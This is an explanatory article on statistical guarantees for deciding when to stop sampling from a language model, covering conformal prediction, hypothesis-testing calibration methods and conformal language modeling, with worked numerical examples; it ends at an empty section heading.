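# Statistical guarantees for when to stop sampling from a language model

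## The stopping problem and what a calibration set can promise

A stopping rule determines when a language model has done enough work on a question. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a distribution it computes from the text so far. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. More computation often produces a better answer, and Bay and Yearick (2026) describe two ways to use it in *When More Sampling Hurts*. A user can draw more complete answers to the same question, or let the model extend a single chain of reasoning, which is the working it writes out before its answer. The total computation is roughly the number of answers times the length of each.

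Either way, the user has to decide when to stop. If they stop too early, they risk an error that a little more work would have avoided, and if they stop too late, they waste tokens. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the gain from repeated sampling by drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem from open models. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer within 100 samples for 82.9% of problems. Increasing the number of samples a hundredfold, to 10,000, raised this to 98.44%.

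Most users also want more than a set of samples that includes a right answer. When Brown and colleagues picked one answer from the samples, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. Bay and Yearick explain that accuracy plateaus because a vote converges on the model's most common answer, and when that answer is wrong, more samples only make the wrong choice more certain. The weaker goal, a set that contains at least one good answer, is the simplest to analyse. *Miscoverage* is the event that the set contains none.

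### When every sample has the same known chance

Suppose that each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that the user knows p. Then k samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. A user who will accept miscoverage of at most α (the *risk target*) needs (1 − p)^k ≤ α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

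k ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.1 the ratio is 6.46, so the user needs 7 samples. Six would leave a miscoverage of 11.8%, and seven leave 8.2%. Tightening the target tenfold, to 1%, takes only 13 samples, because each draw removes 30% of whatever risk remains. If the user also has a *verifier*, a program or model that checks answers, and it makes no mistakes, sampling can end at the first right answer. With a cap of seven that happens after about 3.1 samples on average.

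In practice nobody knows p. Estimating it for a question means grading many samples, and a user who could grade them would already have the answer. p also differs from question to question, and putting its average into the formula gives a result that is far too optimistic. Suppose half the questions have p = 0.59 and half have p = 0.01, so the average is still 0.3. Seven samples now leave a miscoverage of 47%, nearly all of it from the hard questions. Reaching 10% takes 161 samples.

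Real models behave much like this. Bay and Yearick used records released by Brown and colleagues to calculate that a single sample from Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answers a MATH problem with average probability 0.27. At that rate, the formula predicts 15% miscoverage after six samples, but the measured miscoverage was still 17.1% after a hundred.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. On any one problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with k, as in the toy formula, and the paper confirms this on 128 MATH problems with the Pythia models. The average over problems can fall much more slowly, because after many samples almost all the remaining failures come from problems with very small p. The paper proves that the average failure rate shrinks like k^(−b) when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). *More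 Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). Reaching 10% miscoverage then takes 9 samples and reaching 1% takes 99, whereas the toy formula with the average p of 0.5 gives 4 and 7.

For some questions p is zero, or so close to zero that the difference doesn't matter in practice. None of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem from CodeContests, a set of programming-competition tasks, in 10,000 attempts at each. No finite number of failures can show whether p is zero or just very small, because a question with p = 1/100,000 would go unsolved through 10,000 samples about nine times in ten. If the model cannot solve 15% of a user's questions, no number of samples brings miscoverage down to 10%, and a sound method has to be able to report that the target is unreachable.

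Even the toy formula doesn't apply to a single chain of reasoning, because each step depends on the steps before it and there are no independent tries to count.

### Split conformal prediction

We can avoid these problems by measuring how often a given rule errs instead of trying to determine p. This requires a *calibration set*, a set of questions with known answers that is held out from training and used only to set the rule. Split conformal prediction is the basic technique for turning such a set into a guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the procedure and its proof. The technique is easiest to understand with multiple-choice questions.

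Take a model that gives each option a probability, and a user who wants a set of options that contains the right one at least 80% of the time (α = 0.2). The user has ten calibration questions. The score of a question is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model was badly wrong. Sorted, the ten scores are

0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.38, 0.47, 0.62, 0.90.

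With n calibration questions, split conformal prediction sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.62. This is slightly higher than the eighth score, 0.47, which 80% of the scores already lie at or below. For a new question, the user keeps every option with a score of at most 0.62, which means a probability of at least 0.38. If the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.41, 0.03 and 0.01, the set contains the first two.

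This works because the new question's correct option also has a score, which brings the number of scores to eleven, although the user can't compute it without knowing which option is correct. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven. The correct option is in the set exactly when its score is among the lowest nine, which has probability 9/11, or 81.8%. Using the eighth score instead would have given 8/11, or 72.7%, which is below the target. The adjustment from n to n + 1 counts the new question.

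For any n, the same argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α and, when no two scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With too few calibration questions, the position exceeds n and the procedure returns every option. For 90% coverage, this happens with fewer than nine questions.

Formally, "nothing marks out the new question" means that the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable. Random variables are *exchangeable* if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives two standard cases: independent draws from one distribution, and draws without replacement from a finite collection. Exchangeable variables all have the same distribution, but they need not be independent. For a stopping rule, the questions asked in deployment must be ones that could just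 as well have landed in the calibration set, and this condition can fail when users change what they ask.

The argument requires no other assumption about the data, so statisticians call the guarantee *distribution-free*. The only requirement on the model is that the scoring was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration answers. A poor model's sets still contain the right answer 80% of the time, but they are large. If the scores were pure noise, the sets would be random selections of options, large enough to include the right one that often.

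### From a list of options to all possible text

The last step of the recipe goes through every possible answer and keeps those that score below the threshold. This is easy with four options, but a language model's possible answers are all strings of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of twenty tokens. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Language Modeling* that nobody can enumerate all possible answers, and that there is little way to explore them other than sampling from the model. Free text also has no single correct answer to score, since many wordings may be acceptable. They therefore use a grading function that accepts or rejects each answer, and the accepted answers are called *admissible*.

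They calibrated the sampling procedure itself. The sampler adds answers to a set and tracks a *stopping signal*, such as an estimate of how likely the set is to contain an admissible answer. Sampling ends when the signal crosses a threshold. (Their full algorithm has two more thresholds, for discarding weak and repetitive samples.) The threshold or thresholds a rule uses are its *threshold setting*, written λ. For each candidate λ, the user can run the sampler on the calibration questions and record a *loss* for each question: 1 if the returned set contains no admissible answer, 0 if it does. The *risk* R(λ) is the average loss over the whole population of questions, of which the calibration set is only a sample.

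The same setup works when the answers are not separate samples. For a single chain of reasoning, the loss can be 1 when the answer at the stopping point is wrong and 0 otherwise, and the task is again to find a λ with R(λ) ≤ α. The loss can also take values between 0 and 1 when some errors are worse than others.

### On average, or for the calibration set in hand

The 80% in the multiple-choice example is an average over both new questions and possible sets of ten calibration questions. If many users each drew their own ten questions and set their own threshold, their coverage would average 81.8%. But a single user may rely on one calibration set for a million new questions. If the ten calibration questions were unusually easy, the threshold is too low for all the new ones.

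When the questions are independent draws and the scores have no ties, coverage varies across calibration sets exactly according to a Beta distribution, one of a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. For ten questions with the threshold at the ninth score, it is Beta(9, 2). About 38% of calibration sets then give coverage below the 80% target, and about 5% give less than 60%. Larger sets narrow the spread. For a target of 90%, Angelopoulos and Bates find that a thousand calibration questions typically give coverage between 88% and 92%. Even then, nearly half of all calibration sets fall short of 90%, usually by a small amount.

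A stricter guarantee covers the calibration set in hand. If λ̂ is the setting that calibration chooses, the two can be put side by side:

- averaged over calibration sets: E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α;
- for the calibration set in hand: P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the *failure probability*, the chance of drawing a calibration set so unrepresentative that the chosen rule's risk exceeds the target. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) suggests 10% as a representative value and obtains the guarantee by treating each λ as a hypothesis to test. Quach and colleagues adopted this form of guarantee for their sampler.

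The idea descends from the tolerance regions that statisticians studied in the 1940s. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction already satisfies it if the user aims a little lower than the real target. It is enough to run the procedure at

α − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

in place of α. With a thousand calibration questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the correction is 0.034, so the user calibrates for an error rate of 6.6% in order to be 90% sure of staying under 10%. This formula is simple but wasteful. Vovk's exact version, which uses the binomial distribution directly, lets the same user calibrate at about 8.8%.

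A calibration set can be too small to support the stricter guarantee. In the ten-question example, even if the user sets the threshold at the largest score, there is a 0.8^10, or 10.7%, probability that true coverage is below 80%. The user needs at least eleven questions to bring that probability below δ = 0.1.

Both guarantees average over the questions served, so a rule can meet its target overall and do badly on one kind of question. One attempt to address this, *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026), extends Vovk's two-parameter form from the calibration set to the individual input.

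The stricter guarantee also needs a stronger assumption about the data. Exchangeability is enough for a guarantee about average coverage, but the textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates requires independent draws from one distribution for a guarantee about the particular calibration set in hand, because the distribution of calibration scores has to be close to the true distribution of scores. As an extreme example, suppose we shuffle eleven fixed questions with different scores, calibrate on the first ten and serve the eleventh. The shuffled questions are exchangeable, so coverage averaged over shuffles is still 9/11. But the first ten questions determine which one is left, so coverage given those ten is either 100% or zero, and it is zero in two shuffles out of eleven.

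## Choosing a threshold by hypothesis testing

When the calibration questions are independent draws, a user can aim for the stricter guarantee that the chosen setting's true risk is at most α, except with probability δ. An observed error rate of at most α on the calibration questions is not enough for this guarantee, because a setting can pass that check by chance. If α is 10%, a setting with a true risk of 11% passes in more than a third of calibration sets of 200 questions. The problem is worse when the user tests every candidate setting and deploys the one that uses the fewest samples among those that pass. Settings that stop earlier tend to make more errors, so this choice favours settings that passed by chance.

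*Learn then Test* (*Annals of Applied Statistics*, 2025) treats the choice of threshold as a hypothesis testing problem. A setting counts as unsafe until the calibration data give strong evidence that it is safe.

### From candidate settings to certified ones

Angelopoulos and colleagues start from a model that is already trained. The user then does the following:

1. List candidate settings λ₁, …, λ_N before looking at any calibration answers.
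2. Give each candidate the null hypothesis that it is unsafe, R(λ_j) > α.
3. Run each candidate on the calibration questions and compute a p-value, which measures how surprising so few errors would be if the null hypothesis were true.
4. Decide which null hypotheses to reject, using a correction for multiple tests that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below δ.
5. Keep the settings whose null hypotheses were rejected. These are the *certified* settings.

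A p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, it falls at or below any level u with probability at most u. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false rejection.

The user may then pick any certified setting, even using the same calibration data to choose it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the correction in step 4 keeps every unsafe setting off the certified list. In that case, every setting on the list has a risk of at most α, so the chosen one does too, however the user chose it. In practice the user would pick the certified setting that used the fewest tokens on the calibration questions. The guarantee covers only the risk, though. The token saving measured on those questions will tend to slightly overstate the true saving, because the user picked the setting for its low token use on them.

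Sometimes the procedure certifies no setting, either because this model can't meet the target or because the calibration set is too small to show that a good setting is good. The procedure can't distinguish between these cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues abstain, returning no setting. Quach and colleagues suggest rejecting the task or giving a trivial answer, such as the full list of options in a classification problem.

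Full reasoning is a better fallback when the loss compares early stopping with it. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, count a loss only when the stopping rule returns a wrong answer to a question the model would have answered correctly after finishing its reasoning. Full reasoning then has zero risk by definition, so they add it to the certified list without a test. If the loss counted every wrong answer, full reasoning would need a test like any other setting and might fail it.

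### Computing the p-value

For a loss that is either 0 or 1, the test needs only the number of calibration questions lost. Suppose a setting loses k of n questions. If its true risk were exactly α, the number lost would follow a binomial distribution, and the p-value is the probability of losing k or fewer:

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) = Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^{n−i}.

A true risk above α makes so few losses even less likely, so the p-value is valid for every unsafe setting. The count of losses is binomial only if the losses on different questions are independent. For a model that samples its text, Dong and colleagues therefore also require the randomness of generation to be independent across questions, and they average the risk over both that randomness and the questions.

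With 200 calibration questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a setting whose true loss rate is exactly α would have 20 losses on average. The p-value is 0.032 for 12 losses and 0.057 for 13, so a single candidate setting passes only with 12 or fewer losses, an observed rate of at most 6%.

Some losses take values between 0 and 1, such as the share of a scan's findings that a generated report leaves out. The binomial formula doesn't apply directly to these. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of bounded variables strays from its mean, gives a simple alternative. If the observed average loss R̂ is below α, the p-value is

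p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²).

This is at most δ when R̂ ≤ α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the same correction as in Vovk's simple formula. In the example the correction is 0.087, so the observed average can be at most 0.013, or a total loss of 2.7 over the 200 questions. If each loss is 0 or 1, the setting can have a loss of 1 on only 2 questions, whereas the exact test would have allowed 12.

The simple formula is this weak because it has to work at any risk level, including 50%, where the loss can vary most. The variance of a loss between 0 and 1 can reach 0.25 when its mean is 0.5, but at most 0.09 when its mean is 0.1. A sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality takes the target into account:

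p = exp(−n h(R̂, α)), where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

With this version, the total loss in the example may reach 10. Bentkus's inequality raises that limit to 11. Its p-value is the binomial probability for the total loss, rounded up to a whole number, multiplied by e ≈ 2.72. *Learn then Test* uses the smaller of these two p-values, called the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. Allowing for fractional losses therefore lowers the limit from 12 to 11 with this combined p-value, and from 12 to 2 with the simple inequality.

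### Correcting for many candidates

Testing each candidate setting at level δ is not enough when there are many of them. Suppose fifty settings each have a risk just above 10%. Each would pass the binomial test about 3.2% of the time, and if their results were independent, at least one would pass in about 80% of calibration sets.

The union bound, also called the Bonferroni correction, tests each of N candidates at level δ/N. The chance of any false rejection is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most δ. With 100 candidates, the level in the example drops to 0.0005, and a setting can lose at most 7 questions, instead of 12, and still pass. Under the simple Hoeffding formula, no candidate could pass, because even a setting with no losses has a p-value of 0.018.

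This correction is usually too strict for stopping rules. Two neighbouring thresholds stop at the same point on most questions, so they mostly fail on the same ones, but the union bound counts each threshold as a separate chance of error.

*Fixed-sequence testing* uses the natural order of the candidates. The user arranges them from most to least cautious before seeing the calibration answers, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first one whose null hypothesis isn't rejected. The procedure can make a false rejection only if it rejects the null hypothesis of the first unsafe setting, because otherwise it never reaches the later ones. The order was fixed in advance, so the calibration answers don't affect which setting that is, and its test falsely rejects with probability at most δ. The probability of any false rejection is therefore at most δ, regardless of the number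 of candidates.

Suppose a rule stops when the model's confidence in its answer reaches a threshold, and six thresholds give these results on 200 calibration questions:

| Confidence threshold | Questions lost | Binomial p-value | Simple Hoeffding p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | below 0.0001 | 0.056 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.141 |
| 0.85 | 9 | 0.0035 | 0.298 |
| 0.80 | 11 | 0.017 | 0.445 |
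| 0.75 | 14 | 0.093 | 0.698 |
| 0.70 | 19 | 0.466 | 0.990 |

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, fixed-sequence testing with binomial p-values certifies the thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.80. The union bound requires a p-value of at most 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083, so it certifies only the three highest. With the simple Hoeffding p-value, the first test fails, so no threshold is certified.

A poor order doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it can leave good candidates untested, because the search ends if the first setting fails. When the user doesn't know where the safe settings lie, the search can start from several places in the sequence, with δ divided equally among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more general scheme, sequential graphical testing, which divides the error budget δ among the candidates. When a candidate passes, its share goes to neighbours the user specified in advance. Fixed-sequence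 testing is the special case in which the first candidate starts with the whole budget and each candidate that passes transfers it to the next.

One simulation compared the union bound and fixed-sequence testing with a bound that holds for all settings at once, a standard tool in learning theory. With 5,000 calibration examples and 1,000 settings, the first two methods both certified settings at a 20% risk target, while the simultaneous bound certified none. The simultaneous bound solves a harder problem than the user has, since it must limit the error of the risk estimate at every setting, including those nobody would deploy.

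### Several thresholds at once

The sampler of Quach and colleagues has three thresholds, one for stopping and two for discarding samples. Twenty values for each would give 8,000 combinations. Under the union bound, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a combination could fail on at most 3 of 200 questions and still pass the test. The combinations also have no obvious order for testing, because one can be more cautious than another about stopping but less cautious about discarding.

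In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) split the calibration set in two and use one part to choose the test sequence. On that part, they estimate the risk and cost of the combinations and keep only the Pareto frontier, the combinations that no other beats on both counts. They order these by estimated p-value, safest first, then run a fixed-sequence test along the frontier on the other part. Because the two parts share no questions, the order is fixed in advance for the purposes of the test, and the earlier proof applies.

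The drawback is a smaller test set. If the user holds back 100 of 200 questions for the test, a combination may lose at most 4 of those 100 at the same α and δ. The highest observed rate allowed is therefore 4%, compared with 6% for one setting tested on all 200 questions and 1.5% for 8,000 settings under the union bound.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried the method on BERT-base, a small language model, with five text-classification tasks. Three thresholds controlled how many input tokens the model dropped, how many of its attention units it used, and how early it stopped passing the text through its layers. They searched a grid of 6,480 threshold combinations to minimise computation while limiting the loss of accuracy relative to the full model. Of the risk-controlling methods, Pareto Testing used the least computation on all five tasks and at every risk target. One competing method,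 from *Learn then Test*, also split the data but ordered all the combinations by p-value alone, so it could use up its tests on combinations that were similarly safe but needed more computation than necessary. A standard optimiser that evaluated only 50 combinations also gave reasonable results, so the full grid isn't essential.

A user may also want to limit more than one risk, such as the average loss of accuracy and the loss on the worst-affected class of inputs. A combination is then unsafe if any of its risks exceeds its target. The largest of the separate p-values is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the combination is unsafe, so adding a risk doesn't require dividing δ further. Adding a risk does make certification harder, because the combination has to pass on every risk.

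### Upper confidence bounds

*Learn then Test* grew out of a method that Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, had built on confidence bounds. For each setting they compute a number R̂⁺(λ) that lies at or above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. With λ arranged so that larger values are more cautious, they choose

λ̂ = inf{λ : R̂⁺(λ′) < α for every λ′ ≥ λ},

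the most eager setting for which the bound stays below the target there and at every more cautious setting.

Any valid p-value yields such a bound, which is the largest hypothesized risk that the test would not reject at level δ. If a setting incurs a loss on 12 of 200 questions, the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05 is about 9.5%, which is under a 10% target. The simple Hoeffding bound is 14.7%, which is the observed 6% plus the correction of 8.7 points. Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact binomial bound for 0/1 losses. For other bounded losses, they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is tighter when the observed losses vary little.

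Their proof assumes that the risk never rises as λ grows, so they need no correction for searching over many settings. If the chosen setting's true risk exceeds α, the search must have passed the point where the true risk equals α, which can happen only if the bound at that single point was wrong. On a finite list of settings, the method is fixed-sequence testing with bounds in place of p-values. The argument about the first unsafe setting therefore applies, and the guarantee holds even if the risk goes up and down along the list, though the search may stop early where the risk rises.

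### Conformal risk control, which bounds the average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, aim for the weaker guarantee, in which the risk is at most α on average over calibration sets. With larger λ again more cautious and losses between 0 and 1, their rule is

λ̂ = inf{λ : (n/(n + 1)) R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α}.

If no setting satisfies the condition, the rule selects the most cautious one. The extra 1/(n + 1) comes from assuming that the new question incurs the largest possible loss. When the loss is 1 if a set of options misses the right answer and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to split conformal prediction.

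For 0/1 losses, the condition requires the number of questions lost, plus one, to be at most α(n + 1). With 200 questions and α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 20.1, so the chosen setting may lose at most 19 questions, seven more than the exact test allows. The exact test is stricter because its guarantee applies to the calibration set in hand rather than to an average over calibration sets. In the example with six thresholds, the rule would pick 0.70, which the exact test was far from certifying. If the user can vary the threshold finely and no two questions change their loss at the same value, then for about 47% of calibration sets, conformal risk control chooses a setting whose true risk is above 10%.

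The proof compares λ̂ with λ′, the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 questions, including the new one, is at most α. Nobody can compute λ′, because the new question's loss is unknown. But that loss can't exceed 1, so any setting that meets the rule's condition also keeps the average over all n + 1 questions at or below α. Hence λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ′. If more caution never increases the loss on a question, the new question's loss at λ̂ is no larger than its loss at λ′. λ′ doesn't depend on the order of the n + 1 questions, and by exchangeability the new question is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore their average loss, which is at most α.

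The argument needs *monotone* losses, meaning that on every question a more cautious setting does at least as well as a more eager one. A growing set of sampled answers has this property, since a set that contains an admissible answer still contains it after more sampling. A single chain of reasoning may lack it, because the model can reach the right answer, abandon it and return to it later. A threshold that stops the chain in between gets the question wrong, even though stopping earlier or later would have got it right. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in *Conformal Risk Control* that, without monotone losses, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

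Their theorem also requires the most cautious setting to have a loss of at most α on every question. With 0/1 losses, that setting must never fail. Full reasoning meets this condition when the loss is measured against full reasoning itself. Repeated sampling with a capped number of samples does not meet it if the model cannot solve some of the questions, and the target may then be unreachable. *Learn then Test* makes neither assumption. If the target is unreachable, then with probability at least 1 − δ it certifies no setting.

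A loss that is not monotone can be made monotone by replacing each question's loss at λ with its largest loss at λ or any more cautious setting, but the rule becomes very conservative unless the original loss was nearly monotone already. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead bounds how much the risk can exceed α. The excess depends on stability, meaning how much the risk changes after adding or removing one question from the calibration set. For general losses on a finite grid, his bound on the excess shrinks roughly like 1/√n. It is 0.16 for 200 questions and 101 settings, more than the 10% target itself, and 0.025 for 10,000 questions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives another bound for finite grids, with an excess that also depends on how fine the grid is. It relaxes the condition on the most cautious setting,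 whose risk need only be at most α on average. For calibration sets of a few hundred questions and losses that rise and fall, testing looks like the safer choice, and it gives the stronger guarantee.

### The smallest useful calibration set

Even a setting that loses no calibration questions needs enough of them to pass. Its binomial p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, the probability that a setting exactly at the target would get through n questions without a loss. Certification requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means

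n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05 the ratio is 58.4, so the user needs at least 59 questions. The p-value is 0.0510 with 58 questions and 0.0485 with 59. When δ is 0.05, the minimum is roughly 3/α, or exactly 29 questions for a 10% target and 299 for a 1% target. If the setting fails on one question, a 5% target requires 93 questions.

Dong and colleagues calculate that the minimum number of calibration questions rises from 59 to 72 when two families of rules share δ equally, and to 90 when five do. In one of their experiments, with 99 calibration questions, halving δ reduced the number of questions a rule could lose from one to zero, and the token saving fell from 19.2% to 7.6%.

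With only the minimum of 59 questions, the test will often approve no setting. Passing requires zero losses, and a setting with a true risk of 2%, far below a 5% target, has about a 30% chance of that. With 200 questions, the test allows up to 4 losses, and the same setting passes about 63% of the time.

### What a weaker test costs

Dong and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for early stopping. They tested 15 combinations of four open reasoning models and five sets of questions. They randomly split each set of evaluation questions into a calibration half and a test half, and repeated this fifty times. The calibration halves had 99 to 660 questions. Their learned stopping rule had 101 candidate thresholds, and δ was 0.05 throughout. The savings below are the average share of generated tokens saved relative to full reasoning.

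| Test and correction | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial, fixed sequence | 22.7% | 39.8% | 59.2% |
| Exact binomial, union bound | 13.8% | 31.0% | 52.9% |
| Hoeffding, fixed sequence | 0.9% | 22.5% | 53.4% |
| Hoeffding, union bound | 0.0% | 8.5% | 42.6% |

At a 5% target, replacing fixed-sequence testing with a union bound eliminates about two-fifths of the saving, and replacing the exact test with Hoeffding's inequality eliminates nearly all of it. The stopping rule and its candidate thresholds are the same in every row.

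Minimum calibration sizes explain much of this. Under the simple Hoeffding formula, a setting with no losses needs 600 calibration questions to pass at α = δ = 0.05. Only the four combinations that used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had that many, and Hoeffding's inequality with a fixed sequence certified a setting in four of the fifteen combinations (27%). The exact test with a union bound over 101 thresholds needs 149 questions. The two combinations with 99 questions fell short, and the test certified a setting in thirteen of the fifteen (87%).

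Dong and colleagues conclude that, at their calibration sizes, the choice of test matters more than the correction for multiple candidates. This holds at targets of 5% and 10%, but at 20% the two matter about equally, because Hoeffding's fixed margin takes up a smaller share of the target.

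## Sampling answers until one is probably right

Quach and colleagues were the first to use such tests to decide when a language model has given enough answers. They released their method, conformal language modeling, in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) applied the method to reasoning tasks, and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) also builds on it.

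The method returns a set of answers, and its guarantee has the stricter of the two forms:

P( P(the set contains an admissible answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability covers new questions and the model's random draws, and the outer one covers calibration sets. With α = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, a user who calibrates once can be 95% sure that at least 70% of questions from the same population will get a set containing an admissible answer. Someone still has to pick that answer out of the set.

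The proof requires only that the questions are independent and that the user can sample from the model. Successive answers to one question can depend on each other. The standard for an admissible answer can also vary at random, for example because it depends on which radiologist wrote the reference report.

### One run of the sampler

The sampler has three thresholds and a cap on the number of draws, which Quach and colleagues set at 20. It repeats these steps:

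1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality score is below the quality threshold.
3. Reject it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the set's score has reached the third threshold.

Rejected answers count towards the cap. If the sampler reaches the cap first, it returns whatever it has kept, which may be nothing.

In an invented run on the question "What causes most of the ocean tide?", the quality threshold is 0.05 and the similarity threshold is 0.9. The set's score is the sum of its answers' quality scores, and the threshold for that score is 0.8.

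| Draw | Answer | Quality | Highest similarity to a kept answer | Decision | Set score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Sun's gravity pulls on the oceans | 0.30 | none kept yet | keep | 0.30 |
| 2 | Strong winds from the poles | 0.02 | not checked | reject, low quality | 0.30 |
| 3 | The Sun's gravity pulls the oceans | 0.25 | 0.92 | reject, too similar | 0.30 |
| 4 | The Moon's gravity pulls on the oceans | 0.40 | 0.86 | keep | 0.70 |
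| 5 | The Earth's spin throws water outward | 0.15 | 0.15 | keep and stop | 0.85 |

The user gets three answers from five draws, and the second of the three is right. The similarity figures are ROUGE-L scores, the measure that Quach and colleagues used. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts, without considering meaning. The right answer here differs from a wrong one by one word, so a similarity threshold of 0.8 would have rejected it.

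### Calibrating three thresholds together

The loss depends only on the returned set. A right answer that the sampler drew and then rejected does not count, so the loss covers mistakes in filtering as well as in stopping.

The thresholds interact, so the user has to test them in combination. Suppose the set-score threshold in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.8. With the quality threshold at 0.05, the sampler would stop at the first draw, which is wrong. At 0.35, it would reject the first three answers, keep the fourth, which is right, and stop. At 0.45, it would reject the fourth answer too, and would succeed only if a later draw was right and passed the threshold. The loss therefore falls and then rises as the quality threshold increases, which rules out conformal risk control.

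Quach and colleagues therefore use Pareto Testing with binomial p-values. Among the combinations that pass, they choose the one with the lowest average cost on the calibration questions, where the cost of a question is

½ × (answers in the set) + ½ × (share of draws made after the first admissible answer).

In the tide example, the set has three answers and one of the five draws came after the right answer, so the formula gives 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. A set-score threshold of 0.6 would have ended the run at the fourth draw, with two answers and a total of 1.0. Because the share of excess draws is always below 1, removing one answer from the average set lowers the total more than eliminating every excess draw. A user who pays for each draw may prefer other weights, which would not affect the guarantee.

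Most of the effort in calibration goes into grading, because the user has to know what would happen under every combination of thresholds, including those that keep sampling up to the cap. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) point out in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* that this takes a fixed number of graded samples for every calibration question. With a cap of 20 and 600 questions, that is 12,000 graded answers, which is a serious problem if a radiologist has to grade them. Their method calibrates sampling and filtering in separate stages and stops grading each question at its first admissible answer. On X-ray reports it needed about 4.2 graded answers per question instead of 20, but it offers only the weaker guarantee, averaged over calibration sets.

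### Scoring an answer and scoring a set

Quach and colleagues score the quality of a single answer by the probability the model gave its text, adjusted for length. Without the adjustment, long answers would always score low, because the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token. They divide the logarithm of the probability by ((5 + L)/6)^0.6, where L is the number of tokens, and exponentiate the result. A one-token answer keeps its original probability. A 20-token answer with a probability of one in ten billion gets a score of about 0.00006.

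The adjusted score measures how typical the text is for the model, which is only loosely related to whether it is right. For a news article about prostate cancer, the model's first summary scored 0.51 and was admissible, while its second scored 0.91 and was not. The calibration makes up for this by measuring how often sets that reach a given score contain an admissible answer, without treating the score as a probability of being right.

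There are four ways to turn the individual scores into a stopping signal for the set:

- **Count.** The signal is the number of answers drawn, and the sampler rejects nothing. Every question gets the same number of draws, as in the toy formula with a known p.
- **Count with rejection.** The signal is the number of answers kept, so a question on which the model repeats itself gets more draws.
- **Maximum.** The signal is the quality of the best answer in the set. Sampling stops at the first answer whose quality reaches the threshold.
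- **Sum.** The signal is the total quality of the answers in the set, as in the tide example.

Quach and colleagues note that earlier work found answers a model gives repeatedly are more likely to be correct. Counting with rejection discards these repeats, so it may draw the most samples on questions where the first answer was already right. The sum has a milder form of the same problem, since a repeated answer adds to the total only once. The maximum avoids it if the first answer scores high enough.

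In two of their X-ray runs, sampling stopped once the sum of the reports' scores passed 0.00028, a threshold that is so low because reports are long. In the first run, two reports scored 0.000015 and 0.000020, and a third scored 0.0054, which ended the run. The grader rejected the first two and accepted the third, even though it placed some scarring in the wrong lung. In the second run, four reports brought the total to 0.00025, and a fifth took it past the threshold. None of the five was admissible, so the loss was 1.

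### Three experiments

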